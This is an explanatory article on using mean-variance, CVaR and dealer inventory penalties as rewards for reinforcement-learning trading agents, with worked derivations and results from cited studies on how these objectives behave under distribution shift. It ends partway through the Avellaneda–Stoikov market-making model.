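# Mean-variance, CVaR and inventory-risk penalties as rewards for learned agents, and how they hold up when conditions change

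## The finance objectives, the learning agent and the ways conditions can change

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. The standard method maximises the average total, regardless of how widely individual totals vary around it. This suits board games much better than trading, because one very large loss can close a fund that was profitable on average.

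Researchers in finance have worked on the same difficulty since the 1950s, and developers of learning agents have borrowed three of their remedies. The first is to subtract a penalty for the variance of profits. The second is to maximise the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The third, taken from models of dealers, is to penalise the size of the dealer's inventory. Dealers are firms that quote prices at which they will buy and sell, and their inventory is the unwanted stock they build up as customers trade with them.

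The variance of an agent's returns and its losses in the worst few per cent of cases depend on the market or simulator in which it trained. The agent then trades under different conditions, if only because markets change over time. Whether it still limits risk as intended depends on which of the three penalties the developer chose and on what has changed.

### Markowitz's trade-off

Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, started from a defect in the obvious rule for investing. An investor who maximises expected return, the probability-weighted average of what each security may yield, puts all the money into the one security with the highest average, since no mixture can beat it. Yet people do spread their money, and sensibly so. Markowitz therefore rejected the rule both as a description of investors and as advice to them, and proposed to count the spread of returns as a cost. His measure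 of spread was the variance, the average squared distance of the return R from its own mean:

Var(R) = E[(R − E[R])²]

An investor who follows Markowitz considers only efficient portfolios, those that offer the least variance for a given expected return and the most expected return for a given variance. Most of these are mixtures of securities. If two securities have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, an even split between them has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, so splitting lowers the variance unless the two are perfectly correlated. In Markowitz's example, sixty railway securities diversify less well than sixty spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly together.

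Collapsing the trade-off into a single number gives the mean-variance objective,

E[R] − λ·Var(R),

where the risk coefficient λ sets how much expected return the investor will give up to remove one unit of variance. For Markowitz R was the yield of a portfolio over one period. For a learning agent it is the total profit or loss over one episode, such as a trading day, and reinforcement-learning researchers call that total the return.

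Selling insurance against market falls brings small, steady income and an occasional large loss. A simplified version returns +2 with probability 0.90, −5 with probability 0.08 and −20 with probability 0.02. The mean is 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. The variance is 0.90 × 1² + 0.08 × 6² + 0.02 × 21² = 12.6, and the −20 outcome contributes 8.82 of that, or 70%, even though it occurs only one time in fifty. With λ = 0.05, the strategy's score (mean minus λ times variance) is 0.37. With λ = 0.1 it is −0.26, which is worse than the zero for staying out of the market. The break-even λ is 1/12.6, or about 0.079.

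The best-known weakness of variance is that squaring treats gains and losses alike. Reflecting the example about its mean gives a new strategy that returns 0 with probability 0.90, +7 with probability 0.08 and +22 with probability 0.02. The mean is still 1.0 and the variance 12.6, so the mean-variance objective gives both strategies the same score at every λ, although the original can lose 20 and the new one cannot lose at all. Markowitz knew that variance leaves out this asymmetry. He connected the third moment of returns, which does measure it, with a taste for gambling, and recommended his rule more for investment than for speculation.

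He also acknowledged that his analysis assumes "static probability beliefs", and wrote that a general treatment would have to let the probabilities vary with time. He offered past averages and covariances only as a tentative input, for experienced people to correct. *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (Georgantas, 2018) lists high sensitivity to small changes in the estimates among the method's main practical faults.

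### Measuring the tail

Banks came to prefer value-at-risk (VaR), which measures only losses. VaR is the return at the edge of the worst α share of outcomes, where α, the tail share, is typically 0.05 or 0.01. In the example, the VaR at tail share 0.05 is −5, because the −20 outcome fills only the worst 2% and the edge of the worst 5% falls among the −5s. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the smallest loss among the worst cases. VaR therefore doesn't show how large the larger losses are. Changing the −20 to −40 lowers the mean to 0.6 but leaves the VaR at −5.

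VaR can also penalise diversification. Kisiala (2015), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gives an example with two investments. Each loses 1,000 with probability 0.04, never in the same scenario, and otherwise breaks even. At tail share 0.05, each has a VaR of zero because the probability of its loss is below 0.05. Someone who holds both loses 1,000 with probability 0.08, which is above 0.05, so the VaR of the pair is −1,000.

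Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, responded by asking what any sensible measure should satisfy. Write ρ for the measure, with larger values meaning more risk. They call ρ coherent if it meets four conditions:

- A position that does at least as well as another in every scenario has no more risk (monotonicity).
- The risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) (subadditivity).
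- Doubling a position doubles its risk, and likewise for any other positive multiple (positive homogeneity).
- Adding a certain amount of cash a lowers the risk by exactly a (translation invariance).

VaR is not subadditive, as Kisiala's pair shows. Variance violates positive homogeneity, since doubling a position quadruples its variance, and translation invariance, since adding cash leaves the variance unchanged. The mean-variance objective also violates monotonicity. The reflected strategy above never loses money, yet at λ = 0.1 it scores −0.26, while holding nothing scores zero.

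CVaR meets all four conditions once its sign is reversed so that losses count as positive. It is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes, or in symbols

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u(R) du,

where q_u(R) is the return at the edge of the worst u share. At tail share 0.1 the example has a CVaR of (0.08 × −5 + 0.02 × −20)/0.1 = −8. The reflected strategy, identical in mean and variance, has a CVaR of 0.

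When returns take only a few discrete values, the CVaR calculation may have to count only part of an outcome's probability. At a tail share of 0.05, the worst cases comprise all of the 2% at −20 and three of the eight percentage points at −5, which gives (0.02 × −20 + 0.03 × −5)/0.05 = −11. Averaging every return at or below the VaR gives −8 instead, because those returns cover 10% of the probability. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) showed in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that this simpler average can violate subadditivity, while the calculation that splits the outcome never does. They also showed that expected shortfall is the same quantity as CVaR. CVaR also avoids an ambiguity in VaR. At a tail share of exactly 0.1, the VaR of the example is −5 under one common convention and +2 under another, while the CVaR is −8 under both.

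Acerbi and Tasche refused to call any incoherent measure a "risk measure". The case for this strong position is clearest for a bank that adds up the risks of its branches. They also argued that a coherent measure makes the optimisation problem convex in the portfolio weights, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* supplied the formula that made such searches practical. A learning agent gets less from convexity, because its decisions are a non-convex function of its neural network's weights, whatever the risk measure.

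CVaR also has a limitation, because it ignores returns outside the worst tail. If the +2 in the example rises to +20, the CVaR at 0.1 is still −8, so an agent that maximises CVaR alone gains nothing from better ordinary days. Kisiala notes that if returns follow a normal distribution, minimising variance, VaR or CVaR leads to the same portfolio. The choice of measure matters when returns are skewed, as in the example, and that is also when a mistake about rare events costs the most.

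### What the agent learns from

An agent might trade one stock over a day, making a decision every minute. Its state is what it observes, such as the time, recent prices and the position it holds. Its action is to buy, sell or wait. Its reward is the change in the value of its account since the previous minute, less trading costs. The return is the sum of those rewards over the day. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network whose weights the training procedure adjusts. Many systems also multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that earlier profit counts for more. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) reviews 167 publications that use this framework, with agents that manage portfolios, price options or trade single stocks.

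A reward is a number the agent receives for one step, while an objective is a function of the whole distribution of returns that a policy produces. The difference hardly matters when the objective is the expected return, because the expected return is the sum of the expected rewards, so the agent can improve its total by improving its steps. Variance does not break up this way, because each day's contribution depends on how the other days went. A day that ends at −5 adds a squared distance of 36 if the policy averages 1.0, but adds nothing if the policy averages −5. CVaR raises the same problem, since whether a day belongs to the worst tenth depends on the results of the other days.

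In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied whether a different reward could get round this, considering only rewards that depend on the current state and action. Economists often express caution through a concave utility function, a curve that flattens as profit grows, so that a sure 5 can rank above an even chance of 11 or nothing. Skalse and Abate proved that, for γ of at least 0.5, no such per-step reward can add up to a concave utility of the original return. If two reward functions rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. That relationship is a straight line, so it lacks the curvature needed to make the agent cautious. This rules out the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities in common use.

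A cautious agent's best choice may depend on what it has already won or lost. For example, a gamble that is reasonable after a profitable morning may be reckless after a morning of losses. A reward that depends only on the present state cannot reflect these earlier gains and losses unless the state includes them.

There is an exception when each state can arise by only one path. The state then fixes everything that came before, and a designer can build a per-step reward that reproduces any utility curve. Skalse and Abate point out that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour if the environment changed. They also set a demanding standard, which is that the reward must rank all policies correctly. If the aim is only to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward exists whenever that policy picks a single action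 in each state. They defend the stricter test because training seldom reaches the optimum, so the policy a developer gets depends on how the reward ranks the suboptimal ones.

Developers who want variance or CVaR as the objective therefore need either a special training algorithm or a per-step substitute. The inventory penalty already applies at each step. The position is part of the state, so the reward can penalize it every minute.

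Engineers have long used reward shaping, which often means giving an agent small extra rewards for progress, but the agent sometimes learns to collect these rewards and neglects the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which extra rewards are safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Over an episode the intermediate potentials cancel, so if the final potential is zero, the total added reward depends only on the starting state. Every policy's score then shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

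A risk penalty, unlike potential-based shaping, is meant to change the best policy. Suppose an agent buys 100 shares, holds them for ten minutes and sells them, starting and ending the day with none. Let the potential Φ be minus the number of shares held, with no discounting. Shaping subtracts 100 from the reward when the agent buys and adds 100 when it sells, so the total reward is unchanged. An inventory penalty of 1 per share per minute subtracts 1,000 over the same ten minutes, which may mean the trade is no longer worth making. A badly chosen risk coefficient therefore changes the best policy, whereas a badly chosen Φ only slows learning. Even a coefficient that was right for the training market can be wrong for the next one.

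### Four kinds of change

In machine learning, distribution shift means any difference between the probabilities of events in training and in deployment. For risk-averse agents, it helps to distinguish four kinds.

Reweighting changes how often each outcome occurs but not which outcomes are possible. For example, an agent trained on several years of mostly calm share prices might then face a year in which turbulent weeks are common, having seen only a few such weeks in training. In the running example, if both losses become twice as frequent, the probabilities become 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, and the mean falls from 1.0 to zero. CVaR is closely related to this kind of change because it equals the lowest mean that a limited reweighting of the outcomes can produce.

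New outcomes are events to which training gave zero probability. For example, a central bank might abandon a fixed exchange rate it has held for years, and the currency might then move further in minutes than it did in the entire training record. In the example with outcomes of +2, −5 and −20, a new outcome could be a loss of 60 with probability 0.01, with the probability of +2 reduced by 0.01. Reweighting the three original outcomes cannot produce this loss, and a variance or CVaR computed from them does not reflect it.

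| Probabilities | Mean | Variance | CVaR at tail share 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.0 | 12.6 | −8 |
| Both losses twice as frequent | 0.0 | 23.2 | −11 |
| New loss of 60 with probability 0.01 | 0.38 | 49.4 | −13.5 |

The strategy with the new loss has a higher mean than the one with more frequent old losses. Its variance and CVaR are worse, but only someone who already knows about the loss of 60 can calculate them.

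Conditions can also change gradually. As more dealers enter a market over several years, competition narrows the gap between buying and selling prices, and a policy that once earned a fair margin for its risk earns a little less each quarter. Suppose the probability of −20 in the example rises by 0.001 a month and the probability of +2 falls by the same amount. Each month's change adds one large loss per thousand trading days, far too few to notice, but it lowers the mean by 0.022, and the mean is negative after 46 months. An agent can in principle keep learning as it trades, which Pippas and colleagues count as an advantage of reinforcement learning over Markowitz's approach. However, they consider this highly impractical in high-frequency trading, where decisions take microseconds to milliseconds.

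The agents' own trading can also change the market. Most training on historical prices assumes that the agent's trades would not have affected those prices, and Pippas and colleagues list this among the field's usual simplifying assumptions. It is reasonable for one small investor but fails when many funds run similar policies with similar risk penalties. When prices fall, each fund measures a higher variance and sells to reduce its risk, which pushes prices down further. Dealers with the same inventory penalty can also drive prices down when they all try to sell the same stock in the same hour. The probability of the −20 therefore depends on how many others have adopted the policy, and a penalty that reduces one agent's risk can make that loss more likely for all of them if many use it.

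## Derivations: mean-variance as a reward

The variance of a day's profit depends on how the steps of the day combine, as well as on how risky each step is. If r₁ is the reward for the morning and r₂ the reward for the afternoon, then

Var(r₁ + r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) + 2·Cov(r₁, r₂).

The covariance is positive when good mornings tend to be followed by good afternoons, and negative when afternoons tend to reverse the morning's result. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy problem in which the second reward is always 1 minus the first. The total is always 1, so its variance is zero, however much the two rewards vary. A penalty on the variance of each reward would penalise this agent even though its total carries no risk. A trading day of 390 one-minute steps has 75,855 pairs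 of steps, each with its own covariance, and changing the policy can change all of them.

### Time inconsistency

A variance penalty also causes problems for an agent that reconsiders its plan. Suppose an agent earns either 10 or 0 in the morning, with equal probability. In the afternoon it can accept or decline a further 2, with no risk. Its score is the mean minus λ times the variance of its total earnings, with λ = 0.2.

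| Plan for the afternoon | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 2 | 12 or 2 | 7 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Take it only after a bad morning | 10 or 2 | 6 | 16 | 2.8 |
| Take it only after a good morning | 12 or 0 | 6 | 36 | −1.2 |
| Never take it | 10 or 0 | 5 | 25 | 0.0 |

Under the best plan, the agent declines a certain gain of 2 after a good morning, because taking it would widen the gap between good and bad days. Once the good morning has happened, no uncertainty remains, so taking the 2 scores 2 and declining scores 0. An agent that recalculates at midday therefore abandons the plan. This is called time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the start stops being best later, even though the agent has learned nothing that the plan did not allow for.

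The total variance is the average variance still to come after the morning plus the variance, across mornings, of the expected total. A calculation made at midday no longer includes the second term. Standard reinforcement learning works backwards, finding the best afternoon action first and treating its value as settled when choosing the morning action. In this example, it always takes the 2 and scores 2.0 instead of 2.8.

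Some researchers accept the lower score in exchange for a plan the agent will keep. Coache and Jaimungal, for example, apply a risk measure to the last reward, add the result to the reward before it, apply the measure again, and so on back to the start. Cacciamani and colleagues are less interested in consistency. They argue that the start is a special moment for a bank because that is when it sets its budget. This is a fair defence of planning from the start, but few budgets would justify refusing a guaranteed profit.

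To carry out the plan that scores 2.8, the agent must also have the morning's profit in its state, because the afternoon's market is the same after either morning.

### Penalising squared profit

One early workaround is Moody and Saffell's differential Sharpe ratio. It rewards each trade by how much the trade changes a running estimate of the Sharpe ratio (the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns).

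Kolm and Ritter, who trained agents to hedge options, used a simpler reward, r − λr² (up to the scaling of λ), where r is the profit over one step. Cacciamani and colleagues trace it to two approximations. The first replaces the variance of the total profit with the sum of the variances of each step's profit, which ignores the covariances between steps. The second replaces the variance of each step's profit with the average of the squared profit. Since Var(r) = E[r²] − (E[r])², this is nearly exact when the average profit per step is close to zero. It should be for a good hedge, because the hedge's gains and losses should cancel those of the option.

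Elsewhere the approximation can go badly wrong. With λ = 0.2, a certain profit of 3 per step earns a reward of 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, while a certain profit of 6 earns 6 − 7.2 = −1.2. The reward peaks at r = 1/(2λ), here 2.5, and any profit beyond that lowers it, even if the profit is riskless. A dealer's inventory penalty avoids this fault because it depends on the position held instead of the profit made.

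### Reward volatility

The obvious fix is to measure each reward from the policy's average instead of from zero. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) did this in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* and called the result reward volatility. One of their reasons was that a bank has to monitor the risk of its positions every day and cannot wait for the final total.

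With a discount factor γ below 1, the return is R = Σ γᵗrₜ, with steps counted from t = 0. Give step t the weight wₜ = (1 − γ)γᵗ, so that the weights sum to 1. The policy's average reward per step is then m = (1 − γ)E[R], and its reward volatility is

V = E[Σ wₜ(rₜ − m)²].

A low V forces the variance of the return to be low as well. To see why, multiply the return's deviation from its mean by 1 − γ, which gives

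(1 − γ)(R − E[R]) = Σ wₜ(rₜ − m).

The right-hand side is a weighted average, and the square of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squares. Squaring both sides and taking expectations therefore gives (1 − γ)²·Var(R) ≤ V, or

Var(R) ≤ V/(1 − γ)².

This lets per-step variance stand in for total variance. The bound treats the covariances as if they were as large as possible. It holds with equality when the reward is constant within each episode and varies only between episodes. If the rewards are independent and have the same mean, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 199 times the true variance. An agent trained on V may therefore give up expected return to remove fluctuations that would have cancelled out.

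An agent penalised for reward volatility may also try to even out its profits over time. In the toy problem of Cacciamani and colleagues, the agent chooses a number a, and the first reward comes from a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation |a|. The second reward is 1 minus the first. Minimising reward volatility leads to a = 1/4, so the agent accepts some randomness in order to earn at a steadier rate. Choosing a = 0 would remove all randomness, while a = 1/2 would split the total evenly on average.

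The same distortion appeared in an agent trained to sell a million shares, priced at $50 each, within five days. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the agent exposed to price moves with a standard deviation of $0.95 a day. An extremely cautious seller should sell everything at once. The agent trained on reward volatility did not do this at any risk coefficient tested, because an immediate sale puts the whole loss into the first step and makes the rewards uneven.

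Cacciamani and colleagues fix this by measuring each reward from the average for that step, so a predictable loss on the first day counts as no risk. Their retrained agents spread the sale evenly when risk-neutral and sold everything in one step when extremely risk-averse, which matches the standard model of the problem. The new measure still bounds the variance of the return when episodes have a fixed length, but the bound can fail if they end at random. For example, an agent that earns exactly 1 per step until a random stop has no risk by this measure, even though its return varies.

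### Mean-variance policy iteration

Reward volatility still does not give the agent an ordinary reward. Maximising E[r] − λ·Var(r), where r is the reward at a step drawn with the weights wₜ, amounts to giving the agent r − λ(r − m)² at each step. But m is the average of the agent's own current policy, so the reward changes whenever the policy does, and standard algorithms assume a fixed reward. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle with a short piece of algebra. First expand the variance:

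E[r] − λ·Var(r) = E[r] − λE[r²] + λ(E[r])².

The last term is the awkward one, because it squares an expectation. For any numbers x and y, 2xy − y² = x² − (x − y)², which is largest when y = x and then equals x². This is a simple case of Fenchel duality, which rewrites a curved function as the maximum of a family of straight lines. Putting E[r] in place of x gives

(E[r])² = max over y of (2y·E[r] − y²),

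and the whole objective becomes

max over policies and y of E[r − λr² + 2λry] − λy².

For a fixed y, the expression inside the expectation is an ordinary reward that depends only on the current step. Training alternates between two operations. The first sets y to the current policy's average reward, which is the best y for that policy. The second holds y fixed and trains the agent on r − λr² + 2λry with any standard algorithm. Neither operation can lower the objective, so the policy never gets worse by the mean-variance criterion.

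Setting y = 0 recovers the squared-profit penalty. Any other y moves the peak of the reward from 1/(2λ) to y + 1/(2λ), so the agent incurs no penalty for a steady profit once y matches it.

An agent that sets y to its current policy's average reward can stay with a worse policy. Suppose one policy always earns 0 per step, another always earns 10, and λ = 0.2. Neither carries any risk, so the second is better. An agent that starts with the first policy sets y = 0, which gives the second policy an adjusted reward of 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent keeps the first. An agent that starts with the second policy sets y = 10, receives 10 − 20 + 40 = 30, and keeps the second. The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues is also local. It ensures that the objective never falls, but the procedure can still settle on a poor policy.

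Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, adding random noise to every action, and compared it with TD3, the risk-neutral algorithm it was built on. With λ = 1, it scored better than TD3 on mean minus variance of the episode return in six of the eight tasks. The loss in mean return varied widely. On a one-legged hopping robot, the variance fell by 71% and the mean by 3%. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, the variance fell by 98% and the mean by 44%. Three older methods that penalise the variance of the total return learned almost nothing on these tasks, with one exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two of them failed because their updates multiply by the square of the whole return, which is very noisy.

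The same algebra does work on the total return R if the agent can observe its running total. *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) adds that running total and the current discount to the state. The agent's only reward comes at the end of the episode and, in terms of profit, is R − λR² + 2λRy, where y is the average return of the current policy.

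In the example with the free 2, an agent that always takes it has an average of 7, so y = 7. After a good morning, a total of 10 now earns 18 and a total of 12 earns 16.8, so the agent learns to decline. Its average then drops to 6, and so does y, but declining is still the better choice. The agent therefore learns the plan that scores 2.8 and sticks to it at midday, because y is still the average expected at the start of the day.

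The drawback is that a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which of several hundred actions earned it. Cacciamani and colleagues consider this form very unsuitable for reinforcement learning in general, and cite a 2025 comparison of hedging algorithms by Neagu, Godin and Kosseim in which only direct policy search gave satisfactory results. Some algorithms cope with the late reward, however. Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues report gains over specialised methods on simulated robots and on real trading data.

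### Actor-critics with a variance penalty

An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates the expected return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain, Patil and colleagues, 2021) adds a second critic that estimates the variance of the return, σ(s, a). The actor then maximises Q − λσ, evaluated from the start of the episode.

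The second critic learns from a step-by-step formula. Let δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the amount by which one step turned out better or worse than the first critic expected. Then

σ(s, a) = E[δ² + γ²σ(s′, a′)].

The formula contains no covariances because, when Q is accurate, the surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, even if the rewards are correlated. The difficulties above remain, because the formula gives the variance for a policy already chosen. δ depends on that policy's own Q, so a developer could not write down δ² in advance as a fixed reward.

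Jain and colleagues first tried the method on a grid of four rooms containing a patch of squares with random rewards that average zero. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to avoid the patch, but their agent learned to walk around it. They then applied the penalty to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on three simulated robots. The standard deviations below are the rounded square roots of their reported variances.

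| Robot | Mean return, PPO | Mean return, with penalty | Standard deviation, PPO | Standard deviation, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,557 | 1,373 | 400 | 100 |
| Hopper | 1,944 | 1,624 | 810 | 630 |
| Walker2d | 3,058 | 2,625 | 1,100 | 960 |

The variance fell by 93%, 39% and 24%. The reductions look less impressive as standard deviations, which can be compared directly with the mean because they are in the same units. In Walker2d, the average return fell by 433 points while the standard deviation fell by about 140. HalfCheetah was the only environment where the standard deviation fell by more than the average return.

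A second critic is one more network to train, and its errors feed into the policy. Panda, Li and colleagues (September 2026) avoid using one in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*. One version of their method penalises actions whose estimated value has fluctuated a lot during training. The other keeps ten copies of the value table, trains each on a random half of the experience, and penalises actions whose values differ across the copies. The penalty is capped, and their proof of convergence requires only this cap, not that the penalty be close to the true variance. The proof therefore doesn't show how well the final policy controls risk, and they acknowledge that this policy generally need not match the one that the true variance would give.

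The substitute often worked in practice. On a 12 × 12 grid with a noisy patch, the version that tracks movement in the estimates cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500, with little change in the mean. Panda and colleagues also built a simulator from 58,240 sensor readings from a production line for superconducting wire. The agent adjusts a heater to keep the critical current, the most that the wire can carry without resistance, high and steady.

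| Risk coefficient | Mean critical current (amperes) | Standard deviation of return | Average return in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

At a coefficient of 0.01, the standard deviation fell by 63% and the current by 6%. A coefficient a hundred times larger made the returns less steady than at 0.01, so a heavier penalty doesn't necessarily produce a more cautious agent. The largest coefficient gave a higher current than 0.01 did and the best results in the worst tenth of episodes, which contradicts Panda and colleagues' conclusion that it harms both objectives. The version with ten copies was less reliable. At 0.01 it raised the standard deviation from 4.48 to 5.55.

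Panda and colleagues wrote the formula that generates the simulator's noise. It makes the reward noisier near the heater's operating limits and after abrupt adjustments. The agent learned to stay away from those limits, much as the grid agents learned to avoid the noisy patch. If the noise later moved, the policy would keep avoiding the limits until someone retrained it.

### Equal variance, unequal losses

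Even a perfectly trained mean-variance agent has the blind spot that gave the insurance strategy and its reflection the same score. Two simpler bets show how large a loss it can miss:

- The even bet wins or loses 1, with equal probability.
- The lopsided bet wins 0.1 with probability 100/101 and loses 10 with probability 1/101.

Both bets have a mean of zero. The even bet has a variance of 1, and the lopsided bet has a variance of (100 × 0.01 + 1 × 100)/101, which is also 1, so their mean-variance rewards are equal at every λ. At tail share 0.05, the CVaR of the even bet is −1. For the lopsided bet, the worst 5% of outcomes includes the full 1/101 probability of −10, with the rest at +0.1, and averages −1.9. At tail share 0.01, the CVaR is −1 for the even bet and −9.9 for the lopsided bet.

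A small improvement in the lopsided bet is enough to break the tie in its favor. If its usual win rises from 0.1 to 0.11, its mean becomes 0.0099 and its variance 1.002. A mean-variance agent then prefers it to the even bet at any λ below about 5, and accepts a possible loss of 10 for an average gain of about 0.01. Markets offer many such trades, and a training algorithm that searches for the highest score will tend to find them. Penalizing variance gives some protection against reweighting, but it does not limit the size of a single loss. Bisi and Restelli (2023), in *Risk-averse optimization of reward-based coherent risk measures*, later replaced the per-step variance with coherent measures, including a per-step CVaR, and proved that these also bound the corresponding measures of the total return.

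The equal treatment of gains and losses also explains why the agent in the earlier example turned down a guaranteed gain of 2. An adjusted objective, monotone mean-variance, scores each plan as if the agent could throw away part of any gain. Always taking the 2 then scores 3.25, the same as taking it only after a bad morning, so the agent is indifferent between the two plans.

Cacciamani and colleagues found stranger behaviour on a grid where the agent loses 1 per move, gains 35 at the goal and loses 35 on certain squares. They penalised each reward for deviating from the average reward at that step. At moderate risk coefficients, the agent reached the edge of the goal and then made a couple of pointless moves before entering, so that it collected the 35 at a step when it usually did. Monotone mean-variance did not prevent this.

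The penalty on gains does little harm to a hedging agent, because a large unexpected profit on a hedged position usually means that the hedge was off and that a move in the other direction would have produced a similar loss. Cacciamani and colleagues expect large windfalls at unpredictable times to be uncommon in finance. But a fund that buys options against a crash relies on such windfalls, losing a little in most months and occasionally making a lot. If its agent trades only these options, a variance penalty discourages it from holding them.

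## Derivations: a dealer's inventory penalty as a reward

A dealer, or market maker, buys at its bid and sells at its higher ask, and the difference between the two is its spread. Around a mid-price of 100, a dealer might bid 99.50 and ask 100.50. If one customer sells it a share and another buys one, it earns 1 and holds no stock. But customers don't arrive in matched pairs. If ten in a row each sell it one share, the dealer owns ten shares, bought for a total of 5 less than their value at the mid-price. If the mid-price then falls by 2, those shares lose 20 in value. A dealer that has sold shares it does not own loses when the price rises.

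*Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues, 2019) separates the dealer's income into spread profit and inventory profit, here +5 and −20. The paper also describes two ways to shrink a position. The dealer can hedge by selling the shares on an exchange, where it pays someone else's spread. Or it can skew its quotes, lowering the ask to attract buyers or the bid to put off sellers, and wait for the position to shrink.

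In *Optimal dealer pricing under transactions and return uncertainty*, Ho and Stoll (1981) treated the choice of quotes as an optimisation problem. Their dealer is a monopolist that sets one fee for buying and another for selling, knowing that higher fees attract fewer customers. Because the dealer does not know how long it will have to hold what it buys, Ho and Stoll count "the uncertainty about when future transactions will occur" as part of inventory risk (quoted in Herdegen, Muhle-Karbe and Stebegg, 2021, *Liquidity Provision with Adverse Selection and Inventory Costs*).

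Krause (2005), in *An Introduction to Market Microstructure Theory*, works through their solution. Each fee combines what a monopolist would charge anyway with a charge for risk, which rises with the dealer's risk aversion, the variance of the stock, the trade size and the time remaining. Krause trusts the directions of these effects more than the exact formula, which rests on many approximations. In an earlier model by Stoll, inventory moves the bid and the ask by the same amount, so the spread does not change.

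### The Avellaneda–Stoikov model

Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, moved the problem to electronic exchanges, where anyone can post bids and asks. Their dealer is one trader among many and takes the mid-price as given. The model makes three assumptions:

- The mid-price follows a random walk with no trend. Over a time Δt it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance σ²Δt.
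- Customers' orders reach a quote at distance δ from the mid-price at the rate A·exp(−kδ), so distant quotes trade less often.
- The dealer maximises the expected value of −exp(−γW), where W is its wealth at the closing time T, with any remaining shares valued at the mid-price. In dealer models γ stands for risk aversion, not for the discount factor.

The exponential arrival rate follows from two findings about stock markets. The probability that an order exceeds a given size falls roughly as that size to the power −1.5. One study found that an order moves the price in proportion to the logarithm of its size, so the order size needed to reach a quote grows exponentially with the quote's distance from the price. Other studies found that the price moves in proportion to a power of order size, which would give a different arrival rate.

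Exponential utility avoids the time inconsistency of the mean-variance objective. Money already earned multiplies the utility of every remaining choice by the same factor, so it cannot change which choice is best. A dealer with this utility would take the guaranteed gain of 2 after either a good or a bad morning.

To find the quotes, suppose first that the dealer has cash x and q shares, the mid-price is s, and it will not trade again before T. Its final wealth is normally distributed with mean x + qs and variance q²σ²(T − t). For a normal distribution, exponential utility ranks choices by their mean minus γ/2 times their variance, so the dealer values its holdings at

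x + qs − ½γσ²(T − t)q².

One more share raises q² by 2q + 1, and one fewer lowers it by 2q − 1. The dealer is therefore indifferent to buying at s − (2q + 1)·½γσ²(T − t) and to selling at s − (2q − 1)·½γσ²(T − t). Halfway between these two prices is the reservation price,

s − qγσ²(T − t).

The dealer then adds a margin on each side. A larger margin earns more per trade but attracts fewer trades. A risk-neutral dealer maximises δ·exp(−kδ), which gives a margin of 1/k. For a risk-averse dealer the best margin is (1/γ)·ln(1 + γ/k), which is slightly smaller. Adding both margins to the gap between the two indifference prices gives the total spread,

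γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ)·ln(1 + γ/k).

For a dealer that keeps trading, Avellaneda and Stoikov derived these formulas by approximating the exact solution for small inventories and simplifying the effect of future orders.

With γ = 0.1, σ = 2, k = 1.5 and one unit of time left, γσ²(T − t) is 0.4, so each share held lowers both quotes by 0.4. The spread is 0.4 + 20·ln(1.0667), or about 1.69. The table uses a mid-price of 100 and A = 140.

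| Shares held | Bid | Ask | Rate at which the dealer buys | Rate at which the dealer sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15 | 100.85 | 39 | 39 |
| 1 | 98.75 | 100.45 | 22 | 72 |
| 2 | 98.35 | 100.05 | 12 | 131 |

With two shares, the dealer is eleven times as likely to sell next as to buy. With three, its ask would be 99.65, so it would be offering to sell below the mid-price to reduce its position.

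Avellaneda and Stoikov simulated 1,000 trading periods at each of three levels of risk aversion. They compared their dealer with one that quoted the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price.

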